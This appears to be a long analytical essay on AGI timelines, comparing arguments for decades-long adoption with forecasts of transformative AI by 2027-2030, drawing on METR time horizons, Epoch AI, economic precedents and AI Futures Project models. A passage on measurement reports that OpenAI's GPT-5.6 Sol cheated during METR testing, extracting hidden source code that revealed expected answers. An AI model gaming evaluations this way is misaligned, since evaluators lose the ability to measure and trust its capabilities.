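Erdil expects agents to stay slow and expensive because of Moravec's paradox, named after Hans Moravec, the roboticist who wrongly predicted AGI by 2010. In 1988 Moravec observed that computers could match adults at draughts and intelligence tests but couldn't see or move as well as a one-year-old. He thought this was because evolution had spent hundreds of millions of years refining perception and movement, while abstract thought was recent and people weren't very good at it.

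Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, made this more precise by arguing that a skill will be hard for machines if it is evolutionarily old and if being better at it helped our ancestors survive and reproduce. Communication is old, but evolution did little to improve it, because a gifted communicator gains little when the rest of the species communicates badly. Erdil also explained that people judge a task's difficulty by how much better the best performers are than everyone else. Walking and seeing look easy, despite being hard for machines, because evolution has brought nearly all of us close to the same high standard, while mathematics looks hard because talent for it varies widely.

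For remote work, this means AI has been doing the jobs on which human brains are least efficient, and its advantage will shrink as it reaches the others. Erdil estimated that computers are billions of times faster than people at arithmetic, about a thousand times faster at translation and less than ten times faster at the sort of online research that agents did in 2025. He expected agents to become slower and more expensive as they took on work involving long documents, images and many steps.

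Prices since then suggest that a high cost wouldn't last. A report listed in Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* found that the cost of reaching a given level of performance had fallen about thirteenfold a year since 2023. At that rate, an agent that cost a hundred times as much as a person when it first managed a task would be as cheap as the person within two years. But the report's benchmarks covered mathematics, science and games of skill, which Moravec would have expected to be easy for machines, and costs may fall more slowly for other tasks.

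In AI as Normal Technology's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argues that nobody has ever tested the paradox. Many tasks are easy for both people and machines, such as noughts and crosses, or hard for both, such as predicting share prices. He says AI researchers find those tasks uninteresting and leave them out, so the remaining tasks are bound to look like a paradox. Computer vision was the standard example of something easy for people and hard for machines until the deep learning breakthrough of about 2012.

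Narayanan himself is sceptical of short timelines. He thinks reasoning is easy for machines only in closed settings with fixed rules, such as chess, and that in law or science it depends on common sense and knowledge that AI can't quickly acquire. So his criticism removes one of Erdil's reasons for expecting a long wait but gives another. It weakens Erdil's version less than Moravec's, because Erdil allows that enough training data can make up for a worse algorithm, which fairly describes what happened in vision.

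### Why Erdil doubts a software explosion

Transformative AI could arrive soonest through a software-only intelligence explosion, in which AI improves its own software faster and faster while the stock of chips barely grows. Erdil gave about a 10 per cent chance that, at some point in the decade from April 2025, algorithmic progress would run at ten times its usual speed for at least a few months while the world's computing power no more than doubled.

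He had three reasons. A researcher's job is messier than writing code and interpreting results, so automating it shouldn't be much easier than automating remote work in general. Experiments also need chips and data, which additional researchers don't supply. Finally, he argued that many of the important software methods work only at large scale and take large experiments to discover, so software progress would falter if computing power stopped growing. Forecasters usually treat a better method as a multiplier that helps models of every size equally.

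Erdil admitted that these arguments are "not very strong". He thought an explosion about as likely as not if they fail, so his overall estimate of 10 per cent implies roughly an 80 per cent chance that they hold. The first argument may also conflict with his essay on Moravec's paradox, written four months earlier. There he put software engineering and the abstract parts of AI research among the first work that AI would automate, because both are new to our species and the best people are far better at them than typical ones. The two positions are compatible if the abstract parts are a small share of AI research, but if they are a large share, AI research could be automated well before the rest of remote work, which he thinks unlikely.

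His calculation about brains doesn't settle this, because it is about replacing everyone. An AI company short of chips could first use them to run a few very fast systems on its own research. METR reported an acceleration of about twofold at Anthropic, which is far less than tenfold but more than a forecast of no change.

Erdil left Epoch AI in 2025 to co-found Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate all work. Fortune reported that the company, on its website, puts the world's wages at about $60 trillion a year. In an interview that April on the Dwarkesh Podcast, he and his co-founder Tamay Besiroglu were described as having "2045+ timelines". He doesn't appear to have published a dated forecast since, so it isn't clear how much the 2026 revenue figures have changed his view.

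### Whether something essential is missing

Some researchers expect a long wait because they think current AI lacks something that human intelligence depends on, and that more computing power won't provide it.

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, has long argued that a system trained to predict text doesn't learn how the physical world works. In September 2026 the magazine Alliancy reported his view that large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT and Claude, are "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus thinks neural networks need to be combined with explicit rules and symbols before they can reason reliably. He disputed that OpenAI's new model, GPT-6 Astra, amounted to AGI, Expansión reported that month.

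Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that AGI was about a decade away, which is much sooner than Erdil expects. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* recounts that he called AI agents "slop" in October 2025 but two months later described them as "alien tools" that were "rocking the profession" of programming. He could still think AGI is a decade away, since a tool can transform programming without being able to do everything else.

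The most plausible missing ingredient is the ability to keep learning from experience, as a new employee does. Epoch AI built a benchmark for this, EBR-bench, in which models play a complicated board game repeatedly. In July, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported little sign of models improving with practice. An AI that has to start each job afresh could pass most exams and still be a poor replacement for someone with five years' experience in the job.

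Other results from 2026 are harder to reconcile with a fundamental limit. On MirrorCode, which Epoch AI developed with METR, models work alone for up to several weeks to rebuild real computer programs from scratch, some of them tens of thousands of lines long. By July, the best model had scored 56 per cent. ARC-AGI-3, from the ARC Prize Foundation, consists of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, all of which people can solve. The best AI scored about 0.5 per cent when the foundation released it in March, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent in September. With software that OpenAI designed to manage what the model keeps in view, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9 per cent. That suggests engineers can make up for some of a model's weaknesses, such as poor memory, without a new kind of AI. The result doesn't show that the model would get better at a job over months, because each puzzle is short.

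Erdil himself has made the best case against inferring a long wait from what AI can't yet do. His *What AI can currently do is not the story* (2025) describes several such inferences that failed. In 2013 two researchers estimating which jobs computers could take over expected computers to be good only at tasks a programmer could specify in advance. A few years later others described AI as a machine for making predictions, shortly before it began to write essays and produce pictures. A 2016 table of what AI could and couldn't do had no entry for programming, mathematics or answering questions.

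Even if something is missing, the wait depends on how long it takes to find it. The main ideas of deep learning existed in the 1980s but, as Narayanan notes, became powerful only when researchers began running them on graphics chips about 25 years later. Progress then came within a year or two. This time the chips already exist. Erdil argued in the March 2025 essay that AI companies had enough computing power and data to match a human brain on most tasks and lacked only an algorithm as good as the brain's.

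He also estimated how long the search might take. AI research had used between 10²⁶ and 10³⁰ FLOP in total, and evolution needed at most 10⁴⁵ to produce the brain. Having no better information, he spread his probability evenly over the 15 powers of ten between 10³⁰ and 10⁴⁵. He expected research's total to grow about a thousandfold by 2030, which would cover three of them and give a 20 per cent chance of finding the algorithm. He halved that because the model might be wrong, then called the 10 per cent a minimum, since companies can make up for a worse algorithm with more computing power. Without the halving, the same method gives a 50 per cent chance after seven or eight powers of ten. If the total grows a thousandfold every six years, that would be around 2040, and later if the growth of computing power slows.

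## The case that real work and adoption will take decades

Even if AI can do every remote job by the early 2030s, employers will still have to hand those jobs over, and the rest of the economy will have to find a use for what AI produces. Arvind Narayanan and his Princeton colleague Sayash Kapoor think this will take decades. Their argument is compatible with AI being powerful and continuing to improve. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which they call "normal" even though both transformed nearly everything. They reject the view that AI is like a new species, able to remake the world within a few years of its invention.

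### Four stages

Narayanan and Kapoor borrow their framework from economists who study how inventions spread. In a slide presentation with the same title as their essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan sets out four stages with an example of each.

1. Invention. Researchers find new methods that give machines new capabilities, as they did with large language models.
2. Products. Companies turn the method into something people can use, such as a code editor with AI built in.
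3. Early adoption. Some people and firms start using the product. Individuals now make simple apps with AI, for example.
4. Adaptation. Firms, professions and laws change to suit the technology. Narayanan's example is extreme personalisation, which in software could mean a program written for a single user.

Benchmarks measure the first stage, and a model that does well on them may still make a poor product. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, which the American company Epic sold to hospitals. The tool did well in testing, but in use it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it was partly predicting a diagnosis a doctor had already made. Experiences like this make hospitals and regulators cautious,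 and Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly wherever mistakes are dangerous.

Many readers accepted the thesis in August 2025 because OpenAI's GPT-5 had disappointed them. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, replied that those readers might not have understood it, since one product shouldn't change anyone's view of where AI is heading. By the same reasoning, the impressive benchmark results of 2026 don't refute the thesis. It concerns how long the later stages take, so evidence about how firms use AI bears on it much more directly.

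Narayanan gave the latest statement of the view by either author in a keynote at a machine-learning conference in Seoul in July 2026. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) said the framework is correct "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, such as AI that improves itself. He takes self-improvement seriously, but argued that nothing a company achieves in its laboratory will suddenly put everyone out of work. He expects jobs to change radically, with a great deal of adaptation along the way.

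### How long electricity took

The main precedent is the electrification of factories. Thomas Edison opened his first central power stations in 1882, but electricity had little visible effect on productivity for nearly forty years. In 1900 electric motors supplied less than 5 per cent of the mechanical power in American factories. By about 1920 they supplied more than half, and manufacturing productivity rose quickly over the next decade.

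A steam-powered factory had one large engine, which drove every machine through shafts and belts. Owners who replaced the engine with one large electric motor saved little. The gains came when engineers gave each machine its own motor, because managers could then arrange the machines in the order of the work. This required new buildings and new ways of organising workers, which took years of trial and error in each industry.

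If AI took as long, counting from the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022, its effect on productivity would show up in about 2062. Personal computers took less time. IBM launched its PC in 1981 and American productivity growth picked up about 14 years later, in 1995. The same delay would put AI's effect in about 2036. But businesses had been using larger computers since the early 1950s, and counting from then gives a delay of more than forty years. The precedents therefore support a delay of one to four decades, and much of that range comes from the choice of starting year.

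### The tasks that AI can't do

Economists have a separate argument for a slow transformation, which applies even if firms reorganise quickly. Making most products involves many tasks, and speeding up one helps little if the others don't keep up. Economists call such tasks complements.

Suppose a company makes a product that requires 100 tasks, each taking an hour of human work. AI then does 90 of the tasks instantly and for free. Each unit still needs ten hours of human work. If every employee moves to the remaining ten tasks, the company can make ten times as much as before, but no more, however fast the AI is. If some employees can't do those tasks, the gain is smaller.

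Real tasks are rarely such strict complements. A company with unlimited free analysis might need fewer meetings, for instance. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is zero when extra work on one task can't make up for less work on another. If all the tasks are equally important and people spread their time evenly over those that remain, the largest possible gain is

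maximum gain = (1 ÷ s)^(1 ÷ (1 − σ))

where s is the share of the work that people still do. The formula holds for values of σ below 1. At 1 or above, there is no limit.

| Work that people still do | σ = 0 | σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 54% | 1.9 times | 2.3 times | 3.4 times |
| 10% | 10 times | 22 times | 100 times |
| 1% | 100 times | 460 times | 10,000 times |

The top row is roughly the work that would be left in the United States if AI did every job that can be done from home, since those jobs account for 46 per cent of American wages. If tasks are strict complements, output would about double, and even that would require millions of office workers to retrain for physical jobs. This is a strong reason to distinguish the automation of remote work from explosive growth.

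This argument is a weaker reason to expect a wait of decades. A tenfold gain spread over ten years would mean growth of 26 per cent a year, far faster than in the Industrial Revolution. Spread over forty years, it would mean about 6 per cent a year. The limit also rises tenfold if AI goes from doing 90 per cent of the work to doing 99 per cent. So the argument supports a wait of decades only if the last tasks take decades to automate, or if people take that long to move to them.

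Some tasks may well remain hard for AI. The Korea Times' *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence* (2026) points out that AI does best where feedback is quick and answers are clearly right or wrong, as in coding and mathematics, and worse where results come slowly, as in curing cancer. It also cites a calculation by the historian Alex Wellerstein that Los Alamos, where the physicists designed the atomic bomb, accounted for only 4 per cent of the cost of the Manhattan Project, while the plants for making uranium and plutonium accounted for 80 per cent. Even if the physicists' work had been free, the project would have cost nearly as much, though faster work by them might have saved some time.

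AI companies expect the same thing to happen in their own work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a September report on how its researchers use AI, says that the least automatable tasks will take up more of their effort and become the important bottlenecks. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), an October safety report, reports that AI is automating some components of AI research but has not significantly accelerated it from end to end.

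### Use of AI by businesses

The US Census Bureau regularly asks businesses whether they use AI. The share answering yes rose from 18 per cent in November 2025 to 22 per cent in July 2026, and the question stayed the same throughout, so new wording didn't cause the rise. The answer is yes or no, so a firm where one employee uses a chatbot counts the same as a firm that has reorganised its work around AI. A small shop also counts the same as a company with 50,000 staff.

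Adoption rose four points in eight months, which is slow compared with the growth in AI companies' revenue. Technologies usually spread along an S-shaped curve, slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as the last firms join. If the Census figures are part of such a curve, half of American businesses will be using AI by late 2029 and 80 per cent by mid-2033. Two readings eight months apart are too few to establish the curve, but they suggest that most firms will at least have tried AI within a decade. A delay of several decades would therefore have to come from what firms do after they first try it.

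McKinsey, the consultancy, also asks companies about results. *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, found that 40 per cent of firms with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up their use of AI agents, compared with 27 per cent a year earlier. But the share of firms reporting that AI had any effect on profit (earnings before interest and tax) stayed at 37 per cent.

Narayanan and Kapoor would predict this, but competition could also explain it. When every firm in an industry has the same tool, firms tend to compete by passing the savings on to customers, so profits stay the same even though the work has become cheaper. The figure also depends on executives' own estimates of AI's effect on their firms, and it doesn't show whether that effect grew at firms that already had one.

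### Writing code and releasing it

Programming should be the easiest place to find large gains, because the models are good at it and programmers adopted them early. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code. They combined each developer's activity with records of which AI tools the person used, then compared developers who had adopted a tool with similar developers who hadn't, before and after adoption.

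The study measured coding activity in commits, the batches of changes that a programmer saves to a project. Tools that complete a line of code raised commits by 40 per cent. Adding agents that work in conversation with the programmer brought the total increase to 140 per cent, and agents that work alone brought it to 180 per cent. But those developers started only 50 per cent more projects and made 30 per cent more releases, according to MIT Sloan, where Demirer teaches.

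Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to the parts of the job that people still do. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, which means when AI becomes 10 per cent cheaper relative to people, firms increase its use relative to people by only about 2.5 per cent. They also found moderately more new apps in four large app marketplaces, but no increase in total use.

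Some of the gap between 180 and 30 per cent may come from the way output was measured. Agents may inflate the number of commits by saving changes more often than a person would. The newest agents were also recent when the paper came out in May, and a project started with one may take many months to reach a release. Total use of apps is limited by people's free time, so it could stay flat even if the apps got much better. Still, a 30 per cent increase in releases is a large effect for a tool to have within a few years, though it is much smaller than the increase in commits.

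### Real tasks inside AI companies

Most forecasts of transformative AI within a few years rely partly on METR's time horizons. In *The Real World vs the Graphs* (November 2026), Ramez Naam compared those estimates with figures OpenAI and Google released on their own staff's use of AI. Naam, a futurist and novelist, had already questioned AI self-improvement in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026).

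He found that AI succeeded 80 per cent of the time on tasks that would take a person about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He had raised the OpenAI figure to allow for impossible requests and faulty tools. Estimates based on benchmarks were about six hours for Google and nine hours for OpenAI, which is 41 and 33 times as long. The estimate in the original *AI 2027* scenario was too high by a factor of more than 100.

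OpenAI's data come from its researchers' working sessions with coding agents. An AI system reads each session, estimates how long the task would have taken a person and judges whether the agent succeeded. The September analysis left out sessions with an uncertain outcome. The researchers' sessions are much closer to ordinary work than a benchmark is, because the requests are often vague and the agent has to work with the code as it is. The data are also less controlled, because the AI system's time estimates could be badly off and researchers choose which tasks to delegate.

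Part of the gap comes from which people are timed for comparison. METR times a generally skilled programmer, while a specialist in the field may be up to ten times faster, as Naam acknowledges. If OpenAI's figures are based on specialists, a tenfold correction would leave a gap of only three or four times. Naam also credits *AI 2027* with warning that benchmark times and real times might differ greatly.

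Forecasters reply more generally that a fixed gap doesn't delay anything for long. If time horizons double every four months, AI makes up a 33-fold gap in about 20 months and a 100-fold gap in about 27. Todd points to METR's finding that models did worse on messier tasks but improved on them at a similar rate. But none of METR's tasks was as messy as original research, so the finding may not extend to the work that matters most here.

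Naam's more important claim is therefore that the gap is widening. He says that OpenAI's 80 per cent task length grew much more slowly between June and October than either *AI 2027* or METR's trend implied. OpenAI's published percentages allow a rough check over a slightly longer period. OpenAI, in a second *Research acceleration* report (November 2026), estimated how often agents finished tasks without help:

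| Human time needed | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

If the odds of success fall by the same factor each time tasks double in length, which is close to how METR calculates time horizons, the task length at which agents succeed half the time grew about 2.6-fold in seven months. That is a doubling every five months, nearly as fast as the benchmark trend. Under the same assumption, the length at which they succeed 80 per cent of the time grew only about 1.3-fold, or a doubling every 19 months. This second result is fragile because it depends on projecting the curve down to tasks much shorter than two hours, but it is in the same direction as Naam's.

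Whether the forecast is years or decades depends largely on which of those two rates holds. A task that takes a person a year, or about 2,000 working hours, is nearly 13 doublings away from Naam's 16 minutes. Getting there would take a little over five years if each doubling takes five months, and about twenty years if each takes 19 months.

Which success rate matters depends on how serious mistakes are. A researcher who can check an agent's work in a few minutes may be happy with a tool that fails half the time, but a hospital or a bank would need one that succeeds far more than 80 per cent of the time. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026), 27 of 28 OpenAI researchers said they would rather have the company's latest internal model than a mid-career human engineer with a 2024 model. They work for the company and the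 question was hypothetical, but their answers show that an unreliable agent can still be very useful.

OpenAI cautioned that some of the improvement since March may reflect changes in what researchers delegate to agents. Real progress was slower than it appears in the table if researchers have learned to delegate only what agents can manage, and faster if they have started delegating harder tasks.

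Success also varied widely by type of work. Agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35 per cent that involved launching one and 25 per cent that involved writing code to run finished models. If failures are independent, a project that needed all three would succeed without human help about 7 per cent of the time. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives success rates for broader categories, including 69 per cent for communication, 58 per cent for analysis and 43 per cent for building research infrastructure. It also reports that tasks that appear finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of work to correct.

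OpenAI's researchers are experts in AI, they have almost unlimited access to it, and most of their work is on computers. If agents are this uneven at OpenAI, they are probably less reliable in most other workplaces. But a typical office has simpler tasks, which Naam's figures don't cover.

### Is AI different from electricity?

People who expect a fast transformation reply that AI is already spreading faster than earlier technologies did. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a study in which 40 per cent of American adults were using generative AI within two years of the first mass-market product. Personal computers had reached only 20 per cent after three years. They think the comparison is misleading, because a PC was expensive and a chatbot is free to try. Most people in the study used AI only occasionally, so it accounted for between 0.5 and 3.5 per cent of working hours.

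Revenue is harder to dismiss, because few people would pay for a tool just to try it once a month. The combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic has grown faster than the internet industry's did in the 1990s. The commentator Richard Hanania writes that people who think AI is a normal technology, himself included, prefer market indicators to what people in the industry say. Revenue is one such indicator, and so far it supports the opposite view. But a company can pay for AI long before it earns anything from it, as McKinsey's flat 37 per cent suggests, and some of the spending is on experiments that firms will abandon.

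A better reason to doubt the precedent is that AI may eventually do whole jobs. Electric motors needed new factories because the old ones weren't designed for them, but offices already have a place for a worker who reads messages, uses ordinary software and asks a manager when something is unclear. If an AI could do all of that as well as a person, a firm could use it much as it uses a remote contractor. The firm would save most of a salary straight away without reorganising, although it would still have to decide who was responsible for the AI's mistakes.

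Current agents can't do this, because a worker who fails at one essential task in ten needs somebody else to finish the job. But firms needn't wait until every weakness has gone. Coey argues in *On Jaggedness* that today's job descriptions date from before AI, and that employers will have a strong incentive to split messy jobs into parts that AI can do reliably. A company could give agents long chains of tasks they are good at and keep people for the rest. This is the kind of reorganisation Narayanan and Kapoor describe, and it takes time. Unlike the electric motors that factories once had to reorganise around, though, agents can do some of the reorganising themselves, such as writing the software that connects one system to another.

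New firms can also skip the transition. Much of the gain from electricity came when companies built new plants, because tearing down an old one that still worked rarely paid. A start-up that uses AI from its first day has no old plant to replace, and in software it can reach customers worldwide within months. But in medicine, construction or banking it would first need licences, premises and a record that customers trust, and AI doesn't make any of those much quicker to get.

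## The case that it comes within years

People who expect transformative AI within years point to the exponential growth in the amount of work AI can do on its own. If that trend continues, AI would be able to do a year's work by about 2028 to 2030. AI is also starting to do AI research, so better AI should bring still better AI sooner. This feedback loop is the main reason some forecasters now say 2027.

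### Measuring time horizons

METR begins with a set of tasks, mostly in software, and times skilled people doing them. In one example from its original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), a specialist takes about eight hours to speed up a Python program by using a graphics chip. METR then has each AI model attempt the tasks and fits a curve to the results, roughly of this form:

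chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^k)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the model's time horizon, and k sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half, so h is the 50 per cent time horizon.

This often misread number measures how long the work takes a human, and the model may finish much sooner. It is also a poor guide to reliability. If k is 1, a model with a 16-hour horizon succeeds at 80 per cent of four-hour tasks, and reaches 98 per cent only on tasks of about 20 minutes.

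| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | tested March 2026 | at least 16 hours |

The first three figures come from Time Horizon 1.1, the revised test that METR (2026) published in January. A correction in March lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20 per cent, so GPT-5's figure may be closer to three hours.

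METR's original data showed AI models' time horizons doubling about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. The January revision put the doubling time at 89 days for models released since 2024. In April, Kokotajlo estimated a doubling time of four months, and Lifland estimated four and a half.

Doubling 16 hours seven times gives 2,048 hours, or about a working year. At four months per doubling, that takes 28 months. The table starts from March 2026, when METR tested Mythos Preview.

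| Doubling time | From 16 hours to 2,000 | Date |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 20 months | November 2027 |
| 3.6 months | 25 months | April 2028 |
| 4 months | 28 months | July 2028 |
| 7 months | 49 months | April 2030 |

Choosing between these rates changes the date by less than two and a half years. Anyone who expects a wait of decades has to think either that the trend will slow or that it measures the wrong thing. Naam takes the second view when he compares the trend with real work at OpenAI and Google.

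The trend could well slow. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay on the January figures, predicted a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027. AI companies had been rapidly expanding reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its successes and failures on practice tasks. Once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of their computing power, it can't keep growing faster than the total. More generally, the early part of an S-shaped curve looks exponential, so past readings can't rule out a plateau.

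### Where the measurements run out

METR said in May that time-horizon estimates above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had then. To estimate a model's horizon, METR needs tasks that the model fails about half the time, and the best models were failing very few. The estimate therefore depends on a handful of the longest tasks, and how long those take people is uncertain. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks in the January test that take eight hours or more, and it estimated the times for the rest.

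Cheating also makes time horizons harder to measure. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with the same basic software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. The model's time horizon depended heavily on how METR treated such attempts, so METR couldn't give one dependable figure.

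A model's time horizon also varies with the kind of work. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that horizons are about 20 times longer on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check than on METR's tasks. It estimates that horizons on typical tasks inside AI companies are a third to a half as long as on METR's, and it finds no sign that this gap is growing quickly. Naam finds a much larger gap, but he measures horizons at an 80 per cent success rate, while the Redwood estimate uses 50 per cent.

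### Readings since October

On 20 November, METR published a harder test with much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in the title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that those capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Citing the news site The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks AI can finish now doubles about every 3.6 months.

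If a working week is 40 hours, a working year is between five and six doublings away. At 3.6 months each, those doublings take about 20 months from Astra's release in September 2026, which gives a date of spring 2028, close to the one in the table. The reading is also high compared with recent forecasts. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, Cotra recalled that in January she had given only a one-in-five chance to a horizon above about 40 hours by the end of 2026. She was forecasting results on the older test, so the comparison is loose.

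Models did worse on the open-ended tasks. METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning is harder to apply to such work because a computer can't check the answer.

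The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a broader measure of the trend, rose from about 126 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Epoch AI found that growth became about 90 per cent faster after April 2024, and it has since averaged about 14 points a year. Between GPT-5 and Astra, the rate was about 16 points a year. Progress on this index has been fast for two years, but it hasn't clearly sped up again in 2026.

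Anthropic's version of the index shows a recent acceleration of about 1.9 times. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out that the data from public models alone could be read as a single jump at Claude Mythos and an otherwise unchanged pace. The acceleration is clear only when the company's unreleased models are included, and outsiders can't test those. A better score also doesn't guarantee a more useful model. In *AI #197*, Mowshowitz judges GPT-6.2 Astra, the newest leading model in early December, to be intelligent but a step back in many practical ways.

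### How the AI Futures model works

Kokotajlo's bar for an automated coder is 80 per cent success on year-long tasks. If k is 1, reaching that bar takes two more doublings than reaching 50 per cent success, and at four months per doubling it would be reached in early 2029. His April median was mid-2028, which is earlier because of what the AI Futures model adds to the trend. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* divides the process into three stages.

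1. Automating coding. The model estimates how much effective compute an automated coder would need by extending METR's trend. It allows for slower growth in chips, money and staff, and for AI speeding up the research. The trend can also steepen by itself, on the argument that an AI better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon. If the next doubling took four months and each one after it took a tenth less time than the last, the horizon would become infinite in 40 months.

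2. Automating research taste. With coding automatic and chips still scarce, progress depends increasingly on choosing the right experiments. This stage ends with a superhuman AI researcher, whose taste matches that of the best human.

3. The effect on progress. People are no longer needed for the research, and the question is whether AI improves itself faster and faster or runs short of new ideas and chips.

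For the August update, Lifland and colleagues also used the speed-up that AI gives programmers to estimate when an automated coder will arrive. They subtracted one from the speed-up to get the gain, then projected the gain forward at the rate it had been doubling. A programmer who works 1.5 times as fast with AI has a gain of 0.5. After three doublings the gain is 4, and the programmer works five times as fast. Lifland and colleagues prefer this method, though it still requires guessing how large a speed-up would amount to an automated coder.

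In the third stage, better research taste competes with the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. Suppose that software efficiency first doubles in six months and that every doubling makes the next need twice as much research effort. If better taste multiplies research effort by 2.5 at each doubling, every doubling takes 20 per cent less time than the last, and ten doublings take about 27 months. If it multiplies research effort by only 1.6, every doubling takes 25 per cent longer, and ten take almost 17 years. These numbers are invented, but the real ones are uncertain enough that the model's simulations include both kinds of outcome. In some simulations, superintelligence follows a superhuman AI researcher within months, while in others the acceleration fades until the company gets more chips.

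In December 2025 Lifland gave a 30 per cent chance that superintelligence would come within a year of the automated coder, the point at which AI has taken over coding, and a 60 per cent chance that it would come within three years. He defined superintelligence as an AI whose lead over the best humans is twice as large as the best humans' lead over the median professional.

Two models that don't rely on time horizons give fairly similar dates. The economist Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model uses the human brain to estimate the training compute that AGI requires, and originally predicted AGI in 2040. Computing power and algorithms have improved faster than he expected, and with newer figures the median is in the late 2020s or early 2030s. GATE, a related model from Epoch AI, gives 2034. The dates are similar partly because both models base their estimates on the brain, so they are closer to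 one piece of evidence than two.

### From AI 2027 to November 2026

The AI Futures Project has moved its dates later and then earlier again, and its headline milestone has changed along the way.

| Published | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025, with *AI 2027* | superhuman coder | 2027 to 2028 from the group's model; Lifland's own median was 2030 |
| December 2025 | superhuman coder | 2032 from the new model |
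| April 2026 | automated coder | Kokotajlo: mid-2028, previously late 2029 |
| August 2026 | superhuman AI researcher | Kokotajlo: even odds before 2029 |
| 10 November 2026 | superhuman AI researcher | all the authors: likely in 2027 |
| 10 November 2026 | top-expert-dominating AI | 35 to 65 per cent before 2028 |

The November forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown. The biggest reason they differ from the August forecasts, made less than three months earlier, is METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) combined this with METR's guess that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of the acceleration. They concluded that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 (2 to the power of 0.8). By this estimate, reality was five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario.

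The authors then estimated the date of a superhuman AI researcher in several ways.

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend people's own reports of labour uplift exponentially | mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how automated its research tasks are | late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in research speed-up per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
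| Davidson's simple model of a software-only intelligence explosion | some time in 2027, if such an explosion happens |
| Keep only runs of the AI Futures model with a 1.7-fold acceleration in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The straight-line estimate for research taste depends on whether it allows for uncertainty in the settings. The method based on ECI points gives the later date if people's reports of labour uplift over the past year are taken as accurate, and the earlier one if AI is assumed to have given no meaningful help a year ago. The February date moves later if the runs must also show a 1.2-fold acceleration in May 2026, because the speed-up is then less abrupt than in most of the runs kept without that condition.

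These dates are close together partly because several of the methods start from METR's estimate for Anthropic. The labour uplift method doesn't use that estimate and gives the latest date, even though the authors suspect that people overstate how much AI helps them. But the extrapolations of research taste, labour uplift and Anthropic's automation figures all leave out further acceleration as AI takes over more of the research, so their dates are too late if that feedback loop is real.

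METR said it wouldn't be surprised by anything between 1.3 and 3 times the old pace. If the true figure is 1.3, the same calculation gives an AI-driven acceleration of about 1.2. That is no more than the authors assumed for May in the slower version of their model, so the case for 2027 would lose much of its support.

### Why the earlier model missed it

In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive, gave less than a 4 per cent chance of a 1.7-fold acceleration by November. Either something unlikely happened, METR's estimate is too high, or the model was wrong. Lifland and colleagues mostly blame the model. They examined its settings and structure but called the analysis highly preliminary and reached no strong conclusions. One of the main problems they suspect is the way the model handles coding AI that is close to a full automated coder.

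In December 2025, the group moved its dates later because it had lowered its estimate of how much AI speeds up research before coding is fully automated. If METR is right about Anthropic, that reduction was probably a mistake, or at least much too large.

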